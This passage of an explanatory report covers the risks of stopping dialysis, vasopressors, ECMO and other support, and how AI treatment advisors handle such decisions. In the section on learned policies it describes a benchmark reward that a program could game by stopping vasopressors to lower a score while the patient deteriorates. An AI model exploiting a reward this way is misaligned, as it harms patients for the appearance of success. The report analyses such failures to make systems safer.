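In the criteria group, 70 patients recovered and 39 did not, so the odds of recovery were 1.79. In the scheduled group, the odds were 55 to 54, or 1.02. The odds ratio is therefore 1.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 3.03. The interval just excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

The trial assigned its 220 patients at random, but some differences between the groups remained by chance. The criteria group was younger (55 against 59 years) and had a smaller share of white patients (53% against 68%). Younger kidneys tend to heal better, so age may explain part of the group's advantage. After a planned adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity and earlier kidney function, the odds ratio fell to 1.56 and its interval widened to 0.86–2.84. If half of patients recover on the usual schedule, that interval corresponds to a recovery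 rate of about 46% to 74% with the criteria.

The two analyses give fairly similar estimates, so falling on either side of a statistical threshold doesn't make one a success and the other a failure. Sensible Medicine's *Initial Impressions of the LIBERATE-D Trial* asks why the researchers tried to prove the criteria better. Fewer sessions are cheaper and less of a burden, so showing that recovery was not much worse might have been enough. That is a fair point about recovery, but the early deaths would still need explaining, and Liu and colleagues themselves call for a larger trial.

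### The patients whose doctors said no

The researchers assessed 909 patients and randomised 221. Clinical teams declined to let nearly 400 of the others take part. Some teams may have thought it unsafe for their patients to miss sessions. Others may have disliked the extra work, since deciding on dialysis by criteria requires someone to examine the patient and check blood results every day.

For an AI advisor, this matters more than the statistical adjustment. The trial's comparison was fair, but it included only patients whose doctors were already willing to skip sessions. As with extubation, when an advisor disagrees with the specialist, the patient is probably of a kind that the advisor's evidence doesn't cover.

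Software also could not reproduce the trial's treatment by applying only the numerical limits. Doctors' judgement, mainly about excess fluid or symptoms of waste build-up, triggered 46% of the sessions in the criteria group. High urea triggered 36%, potassium 13% and low oxygen 8%. A program that recommended dialysis only when a number crossed its limit would not recommend many of the sessions that patients in the trial received, and nobody has tested that stricter policy. The advice would also change little in some hospitals, where kidney specialists already offered dialysis only for such reasons, according to a doctor who commented on the Sensible Medicine article.

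### Harm from continuing, and making up a missed session

Dialysis can injure the kidneys it is supporting. If the machine removes fluid from the blood faster than fluid from the tissues can replace it, blood pressure falls and the kidneys receive less blood. *What is the best dialysis regimen for severe AKI* (Chou, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanning study of people on long-term dialysis in which blood flow to the kidneys fell by about 18% during a standard session. Contact with the tubing and filter also provokes inflammation, and the catheter can become infected. Chou and colleagues caution that direct evidence linking drops in blood pressure during dialysis to failed recovery is limited, because sicker patients have both more often. Stronger evidence that dialysis can injure the kidneys comes from STARRT-AKI, a large randomised trial of when to start it. Starting early did not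 save lives, and it left more survivors dependent on dialysis at 90 days.

Dialysis often continues by default after the patient goes home. Neyra, Gewin and colleagues report in *Challenges in the Care of Patients with AKI Receiving Outpatient Dialysis* that up to a third of survivors leave hospital still on dialysis, and that 20–60% of these later recover enough to stop. Yet in another study, 72% of the outpatients who recovered went straight from their original prescription to no dialysis, according to HealthDay's *Similar Management Seen for Dialysis-Requiring AKI, ESKD Patients* (2023). This suggests that few clinics reduce dialysis gradually to test the kidneys, so some of these patients may have stayed on it longer than necessary. An advisor that says nothing about a standing prescription therefore favors continuing dialysis.

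Ian McCoy, who led the outpatient study, warned in Healio's *Brief dialysis may be best approach for some patients with AKI* (2023) that patients who come off dialysis too quickly can become breathless or develop electrolyte problems that disturb the heart rhythm. In hospital, potassium, acidity and fluid usually worsen over hours or days, so daily tests leave time to restart if the patient still has a working catheter and a machine and staff are free. A patient who passes no urine has much less time, and one at home may not have another blood test for days. Advice to skip a session should therefore include a time for the next blood test and a level at which to resume dialysis.

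### Signs of recovery and the models that use them

Urine output is the best single sign that a patient can stop dialysis. Chou and colleagues report that patients who pass more than 400 millilitres a day without diuretics, or more than 2,300 with them, have a better than 80% chance of stopping continuous dialysis successfully. Continuous dialysis runs slowly around the clock and suits patients with unstable blood pressure. No threshold has proved reliable everywhere. A creatinine clearance below 11 is probably too low to stop, but the safe level is uncertain. Blood creatinine can fall even if the kidneys aren't recovering, because dialysis also removes it and patients who are losing muscle produce less of it. Staff can measure kidney function better by collecting urine for 6–24 hours before the next session.

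Even a sensible checklist leaves much uncertainty about whether a patient can safely stop dialysis. In *Prediction model for successful liberation from continuous renal replacement therapy*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 447 patients at a Shanghai hospital at their first planned attempt to stop. The checklist required adequate urine for 12 hours, stable creatinine, safe potassium and acidity, and steady blood pressure. Of the 404 patients with a record of meeting every item, 180 (45%) were back on dialysis or dead within seven days. Across all 447 patients, 206 attempts failed. Staff restarted dialysis in 190 of these cases, and the other 16 patients died before it was restarted.

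The group's model turns six measurements from the previous 24 hours into a score:

score = −2.620 − 0.171 × SOFA − 0.669 × sepsis + 0.107 × (urine in mL ÷ 100) + 0.039 × (% fall in creatinine) + 0.050 × (mean blood pressure) − 0.965 × vasopressor

SOFA measures the severity of organ failure. Sepsis (meaning kidney injury associated with sepsis) and vasopressor use each count as 1 if present and 0 if not. The probability of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). A patient with a SOFA of 8, no sepsis, 1,400 millilitres of urine, a 25% fall in creatinine, a mean blood pressure of 78 and no vasopressor has a predicted chance of success of 91.6%. If the same patient produced only 400 millilitres of urine, the chance would be 79%, and if they also had sepsis and were on a vasopressor, it would be 42%.

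Hu and colleagues built the model on patients from 2019–2022 and tested it on 143 from the next two years, where its AUC was 0.853. It was wrong about 19 of the 83 patients for whom it predicted success and 12 of the 60 for whom it predicted failure. Urine output and creatinine alone gave an AUC of 0.803, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose the cutoff, 52.9%, to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity. That treats a given rate of premature removal and the same rate of needless continuation as equally bad, which is a value judgement that a user of the model might not notice.

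Success rates also vary greatly between hospitals. They were 54% in Shanghai and 84.6% in *Successful Liberation from Acute Kidney Replacement Therapy in Critically Ill Patients*, a Brazilian study of 156 patients. If the Shanghai model kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 81% of attempts succeed, its advice to stop would be right 93% of the time, but its advice to continue would be right only about half the time.

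A French score called UNDERSCORE also performed worse in new patients. EMJ's *Predicting RRT weaning success in ICU patients* reports an AUC of 0.86 in the patients used to develop it and 0.73 in 415 Swiss patients, 81% of whom came off dialysis successfully. Three of the score's six inputs, including urine output, are measured after dialysis stops, so it can help staff decide how closely to watch a patient who has already stopped, but not whether to stop. *Position Statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* mentions machine-learning models with AUCs of up to 0.95 and says they still need testing in other hospitals.

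Old records are a poor guide to timing too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Landmark-specific phenotypic heterogeneity in CRRT discontinuation timing*, studied 1,432 Boston patients still on continuous dialysis 48 hours after starting. In the first main analysis, stopping within the next day was associated with a 36% higher death rate. Two other methods, designed to account for changes in patients' condition or treatment over time, gave smaller estimates, and both were consistent with no effect.

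The records use one label, "dialysis stopped", for very different events. Zhou and colleagues counted 448 patients who stopped dialysis within 30 days, of whom 159 stayed off it, 129 restarted within 72 hours and 160 died. The exact numbers are doubtful, because the paper also counts 512 patients as still on continuous dialysis at 30 days, which doesn't fit the much shorter treatment times it reports. But some of the deaths probably followed a decision to end treatment, and the database did not consistently record changes in treatment goals. A model trained to predict "dialysis stopped" would therefore treat recovering and dying patients as having the same outcome.

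### Ending long-term dialysis

In chronic kidney failure, the kidneys will not recover, and the question is whether the patient wants to continue dialysis. *Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal* (So and Li, 2024) examined 239 deaths after withdrawal in western Sydney. The median time from last session to death was six days for the 186 people on haemodialysis, which filters the blood through a machine, and four days for the 53 on peritoneal dialysis, which uses fluid in the abdomen. About a third of each group lived beyond a week, and 13% beyond two weeks. Haemodialysis patients who still passed urine lived longer. *A review of supportive care for older people* gives a mean survival of 10 days and mentions one study with survival of up to 48 days.

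So and Li included only people whose recorded cause of death was withdrawal, which leaves out anyone who stopped dialysis, changed their mind and resumed. Their figures therefore show how long dying took, but not how likely death is after stopping. For the first few days, many patients are awake enough to reconsider and could still restart dialysis. This usually gives them longer to change their minds than they would have after withdrawal of a ventilator, provided that somebody asks them.

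Most withdrawals from dialysis follow other illness. *Should We Still Focus That Much on Cardiovascular Mortality* describes 54 deaths after withdrawal. An acute complication such as infection or bleeding preceded withdrawal in 18 cases, the reason was a chronic problem such as dementia, pain or wasting in 25, and it was poor quality of life in 11. In the Sydney haemodialysis group, heart disease and psychosocial reasons each accounted for just over a quarter of withdrawals, and cancer for 17%.

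Some of these reasons are treatable. The supportive-care review advises addressing depression and symptoms before supporting withdrawal. Better drugs may relieve pain. A patient who says dialysis has become unbearable may mean the cramps, headaches and exhaustion that follow each session, and longer sessions with slower fluid removal or cooler dialysis fluid can reduce them. Another may be worn out by travelling to the clinic three times a week but might manage with treatment at home. Someone who remains unsure can agree to a time-limited trial of the changed treatment.

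In Sydney, people who withdrew for psychosocial reasons lived longest after stopping, with a median survival of 8.5 days among those who had been on haemodialysis. They were probably less ill from other diseases, so overlooking depression could shorten their lives by more than it would shorten the life of someone already dying of heart failure. But a person who has had treatment for depression and pain, understands the consequences and still wants to stop has made a decision, and an advisor would obstruct it by continuing to propose remedies.

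### Why predicting death on dialysis isn't enough

Most prognostic tools for these patients, such as the French REIN score, estimate survival while dialysis continues. The decision to stop also depends on how long the patient would live without dialysis, so a high risk score alone is not a reason to stop. Suppose two patients have the same score, and each has a 40% chance of dying within six months on dialysis. One passes no urine and would probably die in about a week without treatment, so stopping would give up a 60% chance of living six months. The other still passes a litre of urine a day and might live for weeks or months without treatment.

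The score may also reflect earlier decisions to stop dialysis. So and Li report that withdrawal accounts for up to 24% of deaths among people with kidney failure in Australia and New Zealand. If the training data include such deaths, the model's estimated risk of dying is partly a prediction of who will withdraw. *Dialysis versus conservative kidney management in older adults* reports that, among very elderly US patients, non-Hispanic white people were significantly more likely to withdraw than Black, Hispanic or Asian people. That difference in choices or care could appear in a model's output as a difference in prognosis.

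A better design estimates survival both with and without dialysis. The American Society of Nephrology announced such a model in November 2025, built from the records of US veterans and a large commercial database, and describes it as a guide to who would benefit from care without dialysis (ASN, 2025). The model applies to people deciding whether to start dialysis, who still have some kidney function, whereas many people have none after years of treatment. Only a third of the Sydney haemodialysis patients still passed urine when they withdrew, so the model would greatly overestimate how long most of them would live without dialysis.

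Even two accurate survival estimates would leave out how the person would spend the time. 2 Minute Medicine summarises another study of starting, rather than stopping, dialysis, in 20,440 older adults with advanced kidney disease. Mortality was the same when researchers compared patients by their initial treatment plan. Among those who kept to the plan, dialysis added about 78 days of life, but patients on dialysis spent about 15 fewer days at home. Two people could accept that forecast and reasonably choose differently, and a survival model has no information about which option a particular patient would prefer.

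## What are the risks of stopping drugs and circulatory support?

A patient who comes off dialysis too early usually has hours or days before lasting harm, but one who comes off a vasopressor too early may have only minutes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden et al., 2020) notes that norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes. Because the drug clears so quickly, a nurse who lowers the dose slightly soon sees the result and can easily correct a small mistake by raising it again. For the same reason, a sudden stop is dangerous if the patient's blood vessels still depend on the drug.

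Other drugs are risky to stop abruptly because the body has adapted to them. Clonidine lowers blood pressure, and stopping it suddenly after weeks of use can cause rebound, in which blood pressure rises above its level before treatment. Stopping some sedatives and painkillers after long use causes drug withdrawal symptoms such as sweating, agitation or seizures. Tapering, or reducing the dose gradually, lowers both risks. An advisor that recommends only "stop" therefore omits much of what determines whether stopping is safe.

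### Reducing vasopressors in steps

Many patients with septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) receive both norepinephrine and vasopressin, which narrow the blood vessels in different ways. As they recover, staff must decide which drug to reduce first, and how fast. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Jeon, Song and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 78 patients in Seoul. Patients could join once their mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, had stayed at 65 mmHg or more for at least two hours on fixed doses of both drugs. Healthy adults usually have a mean arterial pressure of 70 to 100 mmHg.

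In one group, staff first lowered norepinephrine from 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min) to zero, in three hourly steps of 0.1. In the other group, they lowered vasopressin first, also in three hourly steps. If blood pressure held for two hours after the first drug had stopped, they tapered the second. If it fell, they gave fluid to patients whose veins were underfilled, and otherwise returned the drug to the last dose that had worked.

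Blood pressure fell below 65 in 26 of the 38 patients (68%) who tapered norepinephrine first and 9 of the 40 (22.5%) who tapered vasopressin first. The researchers stopped the trial early because of this difference. But among patients who got through the first taper, pressure fell during the second in 20 of the 31 tapering norepinephrine and 3 of the 12 tapering vasopressin. By the end, about three quarters of each group had had an episode, so tapering vasopressin first mostly postponed the fall.

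However, more patients died in hospital in the vasopressin-first group (23 of 40) than in the norepinephrine-first group (13 of 38). The vasopressin-first patients were sicker at the start (82.5% were on ventilators, against 55%), and the trial was too small to compare deaths reliably. Still, a way of stopping the drugs that looks better in the first hour may not be better for the patient.

The trial's fixed pace may have contributed to the falls in blood pressure. *Weaning order of vasoactive drugs* (Michels and Trevisol, 2019) points out that pressure typically fell after more than two hours of tapering norepinephrine, when little of the drug remained, and that clinicians usually taper more slowly at low doses. *Response to “Weaning order of vasoactive drugs”* (Jeon, Song and Suh, 2019) acknowledges that the rapid taper could have affected the result.

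### Which vasopressor to stop first

Most studies of routine care have found the opposite of the Seoul result. *Association Between Vasopressor Discontinuation Sequence and Clinical Outcomes in Septic Shock* (Jin, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of 957 patients in which low blood pressure followed in 61% of those taken off vasopressin first and 43% of those taken off norepinephrine first. In another pooled analysis, the difference could have been due to chance when the researchers included only studies at low risk of bias.

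The disagreement may come partly from how staff stopped each drug. *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock* (Suganuma, Uchino and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in most of the earlier studies tapered norepinephrine but often stopped vasopressin at once. Such studies would be comparing a sudden stop with a gradual one as well as one order with another. At Suganuma and colleagues' own hospital, two thirds of the patients taken off vasopressin first had it reduced gradually. Among 524 patients with shock, low blood pressure followed in 19% of those taken off vasopressin first and 21% of those taken off norepinephrine first, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

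In the vasopressin-first group, blood pressure fell in 27% of the 98 patients whose drug was stopped abruptly and 15% of the 195 whose drug was tapered. This is only weak evidence for tapering, because the researchers did not adjust the comparison and the two sets of patients had received different doses.

The evidence on deaths is also inconclusive about which drug to stop first. *The order of vasopressor discontinuation and incidence of hypotension* reports higher hospital mortality when vasopressin was stopped first, while Alshreef, AbaAlkhayl and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of vasopressin-first weaning versus norepinephrine-first weaning in critically ill patients*, found lower mortality. In Jin and colleagues' own study of 187 patients, 35% of the vasopressin-first group and 31% of the norepinephrine-first group died within 28 days. The adjusted result is compatible with anything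 from 38% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. An advisor has no good basis for insisting on either order. It has better grounds for recommending small steps, a check after each one, and a blood pressure at which to go back.

The apparent risk also depends greatly on how low blood pressure is defined. In Jin and colleagues' study, 73% of patients taken off norepinephrine first and 81% of those taken off vasopressin first had at least one reading below 65 within a day. When the researchers required two low readings in a row, the figures fell to 44% and 51%. Suganuma and colleagues counted only pressures below 60 that led staff to give more drug or fluid, and found about 20%. A model that counted a single reading below 65 as a failure would classify most attempts as failures and tend to recommend continuing the drugs. Some of those brief dips were probably harmless, although more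 than half of Jin and colleagues' patients received additional norepinephrine after the first drug was stopped.

### Sedatives and long-term steroids

Intensive care staff often interrupt sedation once a day to see whether a ventilated patient can wake and try breathing alone. Patients may wake within minutes of stopping propofol, a short-acting sedative, but midazolam can linger for days, especially if the kidneys are failing. The early dangers are pain, agitation and the patient pulling out the breathing tube. A nurse at the bedside can see these and restart the drug, often at half the earlier dose. Patients who have had midazolam or opioids for a week or more can also develop withdrawal symptoms hours or days after the last dose, when the team may no longer connect the symptoms with stopping the drug.

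With steroids such as prednisolone, the delay can be much longer. After more than three or four weeks of treatment, the adrenal glands may no longer make enough cortisol, the body's own steroid hormone, and can take months to recover. Someone who stops suddenly may feel only tired for several days, then collapse with low blood pressure when an infection or operation increases the need for cortisol. An injection of hydrocortisone treats this well if someone suspects the cause. A program that checked the results of its advice only over the next four hours, or even over the rest of the intensive care stay, would count many of these stops as successes.

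### Weaning from ECMO

Venoarterial ECMO, the form that also supports the heart, takes blood from a large vein and pumps it into an artery. Full support is often four or five litres a minute. *How I approach weaning from venoarterial ECMO* describes a daily test in which staff lower the flow by half a litre at a time, to a minimum of two litres a minute, and wait about a minute at each step. The patient fails a step if mean blood pressure drops by more than 10–15 mmHg or falls below 65 mmHg. For at least the next eight hours, staff keep the flow at the lowest level the patient tolerated, because some hearts can cope with reduced support only briefly.

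Other hospitals test for longer or at lower flows. *Evolving Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism with Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* recommends testing for at least an hour at two litres a minute, and not attempting this in the first 48 hours. *Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in adults with cardiogenic shock* lists one set of criteria requiring good heart output and low pressure in the veins for at least ten minutes at no more than one litre a minute. It also describes a stricter test, in which staff slow the pump until blood flows backwards through the circuit, from artery to vein, so the heart gets no help.

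Even a low ECMO flow can mask heart failure. *Using an intermittent flow (“clamp and flash”) method to assess the readiness* describes several patients between 2009 and 2011 who had done well at 0.75 to one litre a minute, but whose blood pressure fell in the operating room as surgeons tried to remove the tubes. They had to go back on ECMO. The team suspected that the right side of the heart was the problem in many of these cases. ECMO drains blood before it reaches the right side, so even a small flow spares it some work. The hospital then began stopping the flow completely while leaving the tubes in place. This is closer to actual removal, but blood can clot in the tubes when it isn't moving, so the patient needs extra blood thinner, which increases the risk of bleeding.

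*Parameters associated with successful weaning of veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* lists three studies with success rates of 61%, 63% and 70%. One required patients to survive for 48 hours after removal without further mechanical support, while the other two required 30 days without it. The remaining 30–39% include patients who never came off support, so not all of them are cases of premature removal.

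Putting the tubes back is much harder than restarting a drug. A team has to reach large blood vessels again, often through damaged tissue, while the patient's circulation is failing. A reduced-flow trial helps because it exposes a wrong decision while the tubes are still in. Delaying removal is also dangerous. *Predictors of weaning failure in case of VA ECMO implantation* reports that prolonged support causes significant complications in up to 30–50% of cases, including bleeding, clots, infection and loss of blood flow to a leg.

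### Switching off an implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Patients near the end of life often choose to have the shocks switched off so that the device doesn't shock them repeatedly as they die. A technician does this with an external programmer, and the patient feels nothing. Breathing, blood pressure and heartbeat carry on as before, perhaps for months.

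This makes rescue time hard to apply. Before a dangerous rhythm begins, staff can switch the shocks back on within minutes. Once one has begun, the patient needs an external defibrillator and may suffer brain injury within a few minutes. An uneventful week after deactivation is therefore no evidence that the decision was right, although it would be good evidence after stopping norepinephrine that the patient no longer needed the drug. Many of these devices can also act as pacemakers. Switching off pacing is a separate decision, because a patient whose heart depends on it could collapse at once.

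### How a learned policy comes to recommend an abrupt stop

The AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment, doesn't plan how to taper a vasopressor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 typical states, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for that state. Each treatment has five dose levels, giving 25 possible combinations. If new blood results put the patient in a different state, the suggested vasopressor dose can drop from the highest level to zero. The current dose is at most one of dozens of measurements that determine the state, and a reward based on survival doesn't explicitly penalize sudden changes in dose.

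Jia and colleagues measured how often a related program, trained on the same US hospital records, recommended a jump between its highest vasopressor level and zero, in either direction. The highest level had a median of 0.786 µg/kg/min. The program recommended such a jump for 35% of 2,160 test patients, while clinicians had made one for 2.6%. At the Seoul trial's pace, lowering the dose from 0.786 µg/kg/min to zero would take about eight hours.

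The researchers then added the change from the previous dose to the program's inputs and penalised the largest jumps during training. The share of patients with such a jump fell to 7.9%, still three times the clinicians' rate. The penalty applied only to jumps between the highest level and zero, so the program could still recommend going from the second-highest level, about 0.27, straight to zero. The figures also combine sudden starts and sudden stops, which carry different risks.

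Some rewards could encourage a program to stop vasopressors. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a sepsis environment that rewards the program for lowering a version of the SOFA organ-failure score and penalizes it for using vasopressors. SOFA depends partly on the vasopressor dose. In the original score, a patient on 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine gets four points for circulation, while one with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets one. Stopping the drug would therefore lower that part of the score at once, even if the patient's blood pressure collapsed. Damage to the kidneys and other organs would raise it later, so whether a program learned to exploit the immediate drop in the score would depend on how well it predicted the delayed harm.

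### The AI Clinician's unsafe-action rules

Nobody knows the ideal dose for each patient with sepsis, but some choices are clearly dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used four unsafe actions defined by clinical experts to make the AI Clinician safer. These actions cover extreme underdosing and overdosing of fluid and vasopressors. Two of the rules use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

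| Patient's condition | Unsafe action | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

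The original AI Clinician learned from a single reward, based on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each action in the training records that broke one of the rules. Clinicians had taken unsafe actions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%). The original program recommended unsafe actions at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original. The retrained version also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

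That is a modest improvement, and a penalty of this kind discourages an unsafe action without forbidding it. A hard rule could block any recommendation that matched the table, but some apparent violations are reasonable. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a brain haemorrhage can justify keeping the pressure high.

The first rule comes closest to addressing premature removal, but it would miss many abrupt stops because it applies only once the pressure has fallen below 55. If a high dose of norepinephrine is keeping a patient's mean pressure at 75, a recommendation to stop the drug at once breaks none of the four rules, since the pressure is still normal at that point. Jia and colleagues' limit on dose changes would catch this case, so a safer recommender needs both kinds of rule.

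Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment doctors had limited or withdrawn, but they also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data. Doctors may have intentionally left these dying patients' low blood pressure untreated. Including their records makes clinicians look less safe than they were and can teach a program the wrong lesson about stopping treatment.

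*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a separate safety analysis, also treats a sudden dose change as a major hazard. In its proposed workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the program's, which would let researchers measure how the advice changes decisions. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians may also follow only part of a recommendation.

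### What newer systems do

Systems from 2025 and 2026 are mostly designed to keep recommendations close to what clinicians have done before. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a "guardian" that checks whether both the dose and the patient's condition resemble cases in the records. Earlier methods checked only the dose, so a series of individually familiar doses could still lead to a condition unlike any in the records. The system also sets limits on physiological measurements, because the records may contain unsafe treatment. These limits are essential for decisions about stopping, because abrupt stops are familiar clinical practice in dying patients and the guardian alone could accept one.

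Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians' decisions. This estimate comes from old records, and such a large benefit from adjusting doses is hard to believe without a trial.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety limit on lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. It also measures whether the program increases treatment when a patient deteriorates. Lactate rises only after the blood supply has become inadequate, so this limit could detect a bad stop but might not prevent one. A test of stopping would also need to check whether the program reduces treatment at a safe pace when a patient improves.

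The system most directly concerned with removal is for small pumps that sit inside the heart. The manufacturer suggests turning the pump down two levels at a time and checking the patient after each change. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds this advice into its program's reward. The program loses points for changes of more than two levels and gains points for turning the pump down while the patient is stable. Using data from 379 patients, it made far fewer abrupt changes than the doctors had and scored better on weaning.

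However, all of these results come from six-hour simulations. The records contain few cases in which pump support was low and the patient was unstable, so the simulator is least reliable in the cases where removing support too early would do harm. Intensive care doctors have not yet reviewed the measures of success, and the pump's manufacturer partly funded the work.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to suggest the doses that clinicians would give. The model generates eight suggestions, and a second program picks the one with the best estimated long-term outcome, preferring suggestions on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. On a scale from −1 to +1, the estimated outcome for 500 US patients was 0.21 better than under clinicians' treatment.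 At a Beijing hospital, the estimated gain was 0.06 and could easily be due to chance.

The selection step doesn't compare the new dose with the previous one, so it has no specific protection against the jumps that Jia and colleagues described six years earlier. Pei and colleagues found that the system starts vasopressors mainly for patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, but they did not report a similar analysis of when it stops them. The language model writes its explanation only after the second program has chosen the dose, so the explanation can't influence the choice and doesn't show how the system made it. A convincing reason for stopping a drug would therefore be no evidence that stopping was safe.

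### Rescue time, warning signs and restarting

The table covers stopping too early in a patient who still needed the treatment. The times are rough.

| What stops | Rescue time | Warning signs | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Minutes without breathing effort; hours or days if the patient slowly tires | Fast, shallow breathing; falling oxygen; drowsiness | Moderately hard: needs sedation and someone skilled at replacing the tube |
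| Dialysis | Usually days; less if potassium is high | Breathlessness, swelling, rising potassium, abnormal heart rhythm | Fairly easy with a working catheter and a free machine |
| Norepinephrine | Minutes | Falling blood pressure, confusion, little urine, rising lactate | Easy if the drip is still in place; takes effect in three to five minutes |
| Sedatives | Minutes if the patient pulls out the tube; hours or days for drug withdrawal | Agitation, sweating, fast heartbeat, seizures | Easy |
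| Long-term steroids | Days or weeks; much less during infection or surgery | Tiredness, nausea, low blood pressure, low blood sugar | Easy, once someone recognises the cause |
| Venoarterial ECMO | Minutes if the heart barely pumps; longer if it weakens slowly | Falling blood pressure, rising pressure in the veins, rising lactate | Very hard: needs a specialist team and access to large blood vessels |
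| Defibrillator shocks | No limit until a dangerous rhythm starts, then minutes | Often none before collapse | Easy beforehand; afterwards the patient needs an external defibrillator |

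## How far can a prognosis be trusted when death will follow withdrawal?

Staff usually notice when they have stopped a vasopressor or removed a breathing tube too soon. But when they withdraw life support because of a mistaken prognosis, the patient's death doesn't reveal the error, since everyone expected the patient to die. A reported accuracy of 100% can therefore mean that a prognostic test is excellent, or that doctors withdrew life support from every patient for whom it was wrong.

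### How a wrong prediction comes to look right

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented patient called Hans, whose heart stops at the age of 62. Doctors restart it, but Hans stays in a coma. After several days of tests, they expect that he will never regain an acceptable quality of life. They and his family agree to withdraw life support, and Hans dies. His record would show a poor prognosis followed by death even if the prognosis was wrong and he would have woken a week later.

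The prediction is a self-fulfilling prophecy in both cases because it led to Hans's death, but he lost a chance to recover only if it was wrong. Mertens and colleagues stress that the decision may have been reasonable in either case. They worry that researchers can't tell the two cases apart, so even correct predictions are no evidence that the test works.

Suppose a hospital has 200 comatose patients, 100 of whom would recover if treatment continued. A test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for five of those 100 and correctly predicts one for 60 of the other 100. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain under two policies.

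| | Treatment continues for everyone | Doctors withdraw support after every poor prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction, poor outcome | 60 | 65 |
| Poor prediction, recovery | 5 | 0 |
| No poor prediction, poor outcome | 40 | 40 |
| No poor prediction, recovery | 95 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0 of 95 (0%) |

The false positive rate is the share of recovering patients for whom the test wrongly predicted a poor outcome. It falls to zero under the second policy because the five patients whose recovery would have exposed the errors died.

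Suppose developers train a program on the second set of records. If the five patients had seemed worse than they were because a sedative was clearing slowly, the program will learn to treat the effects of that sedative as signs of fatal brain damage. It will then predict death for similar patients, doctors who follow its advice will withdraw life support, and the new deaths will enter the next set of training records.

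*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) traces this loop through a hypothetical program that helps decide who receives venovenous ECMO, the form that supports only the lungs. The hospital doesn't offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Using records from 2015 to 2020, the program estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering ECMO to such patients, they die, and when developers retrain the program on the newer records, its estimate falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's records can't show that this group would now benefit.

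In that example, the hospital never starts the treatment. The loop would probably be stronger for withdrawal, because a patient refused ECMO may still survive on a ventilator, while few patients survive the removal of a ventilator they depend on.

Balcarcel and colleagues point out that feedback can also make a good program look bad. If staff act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm, as with the extubation checklist. Accuracy measured after installation can therefore be misleadingly high or low. If a withdrawal advisor's accuracy improved once doctors began to follow it, the improvement would need investigating.

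Doctors' own judgement can become more pessimistic in a similar way. Mertens and colleagues point out that doctors regularly see patients who survived after an optimistic prediction and are now severely disabled. They never learn which patients would have recovered after a pessimistic prediction, because those patients died when life support was withdrawn. The only mistakes they see are predictions that were too optimistic, which gives them a reason to predict poor outcomes more often.

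### What experts thought of 1,431 deaths

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many mistaken prognoses might go undetected in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They studied 2,391 patients who arrived comatose at a Pittsburgh hospital after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. In total, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died, and no one knows how they would have done with full treatment.

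The paper's summary describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, but the detailed results show that doctors withdrew support from 867 patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors may have withheld some treatments, such as dialysis, without recording the decision.

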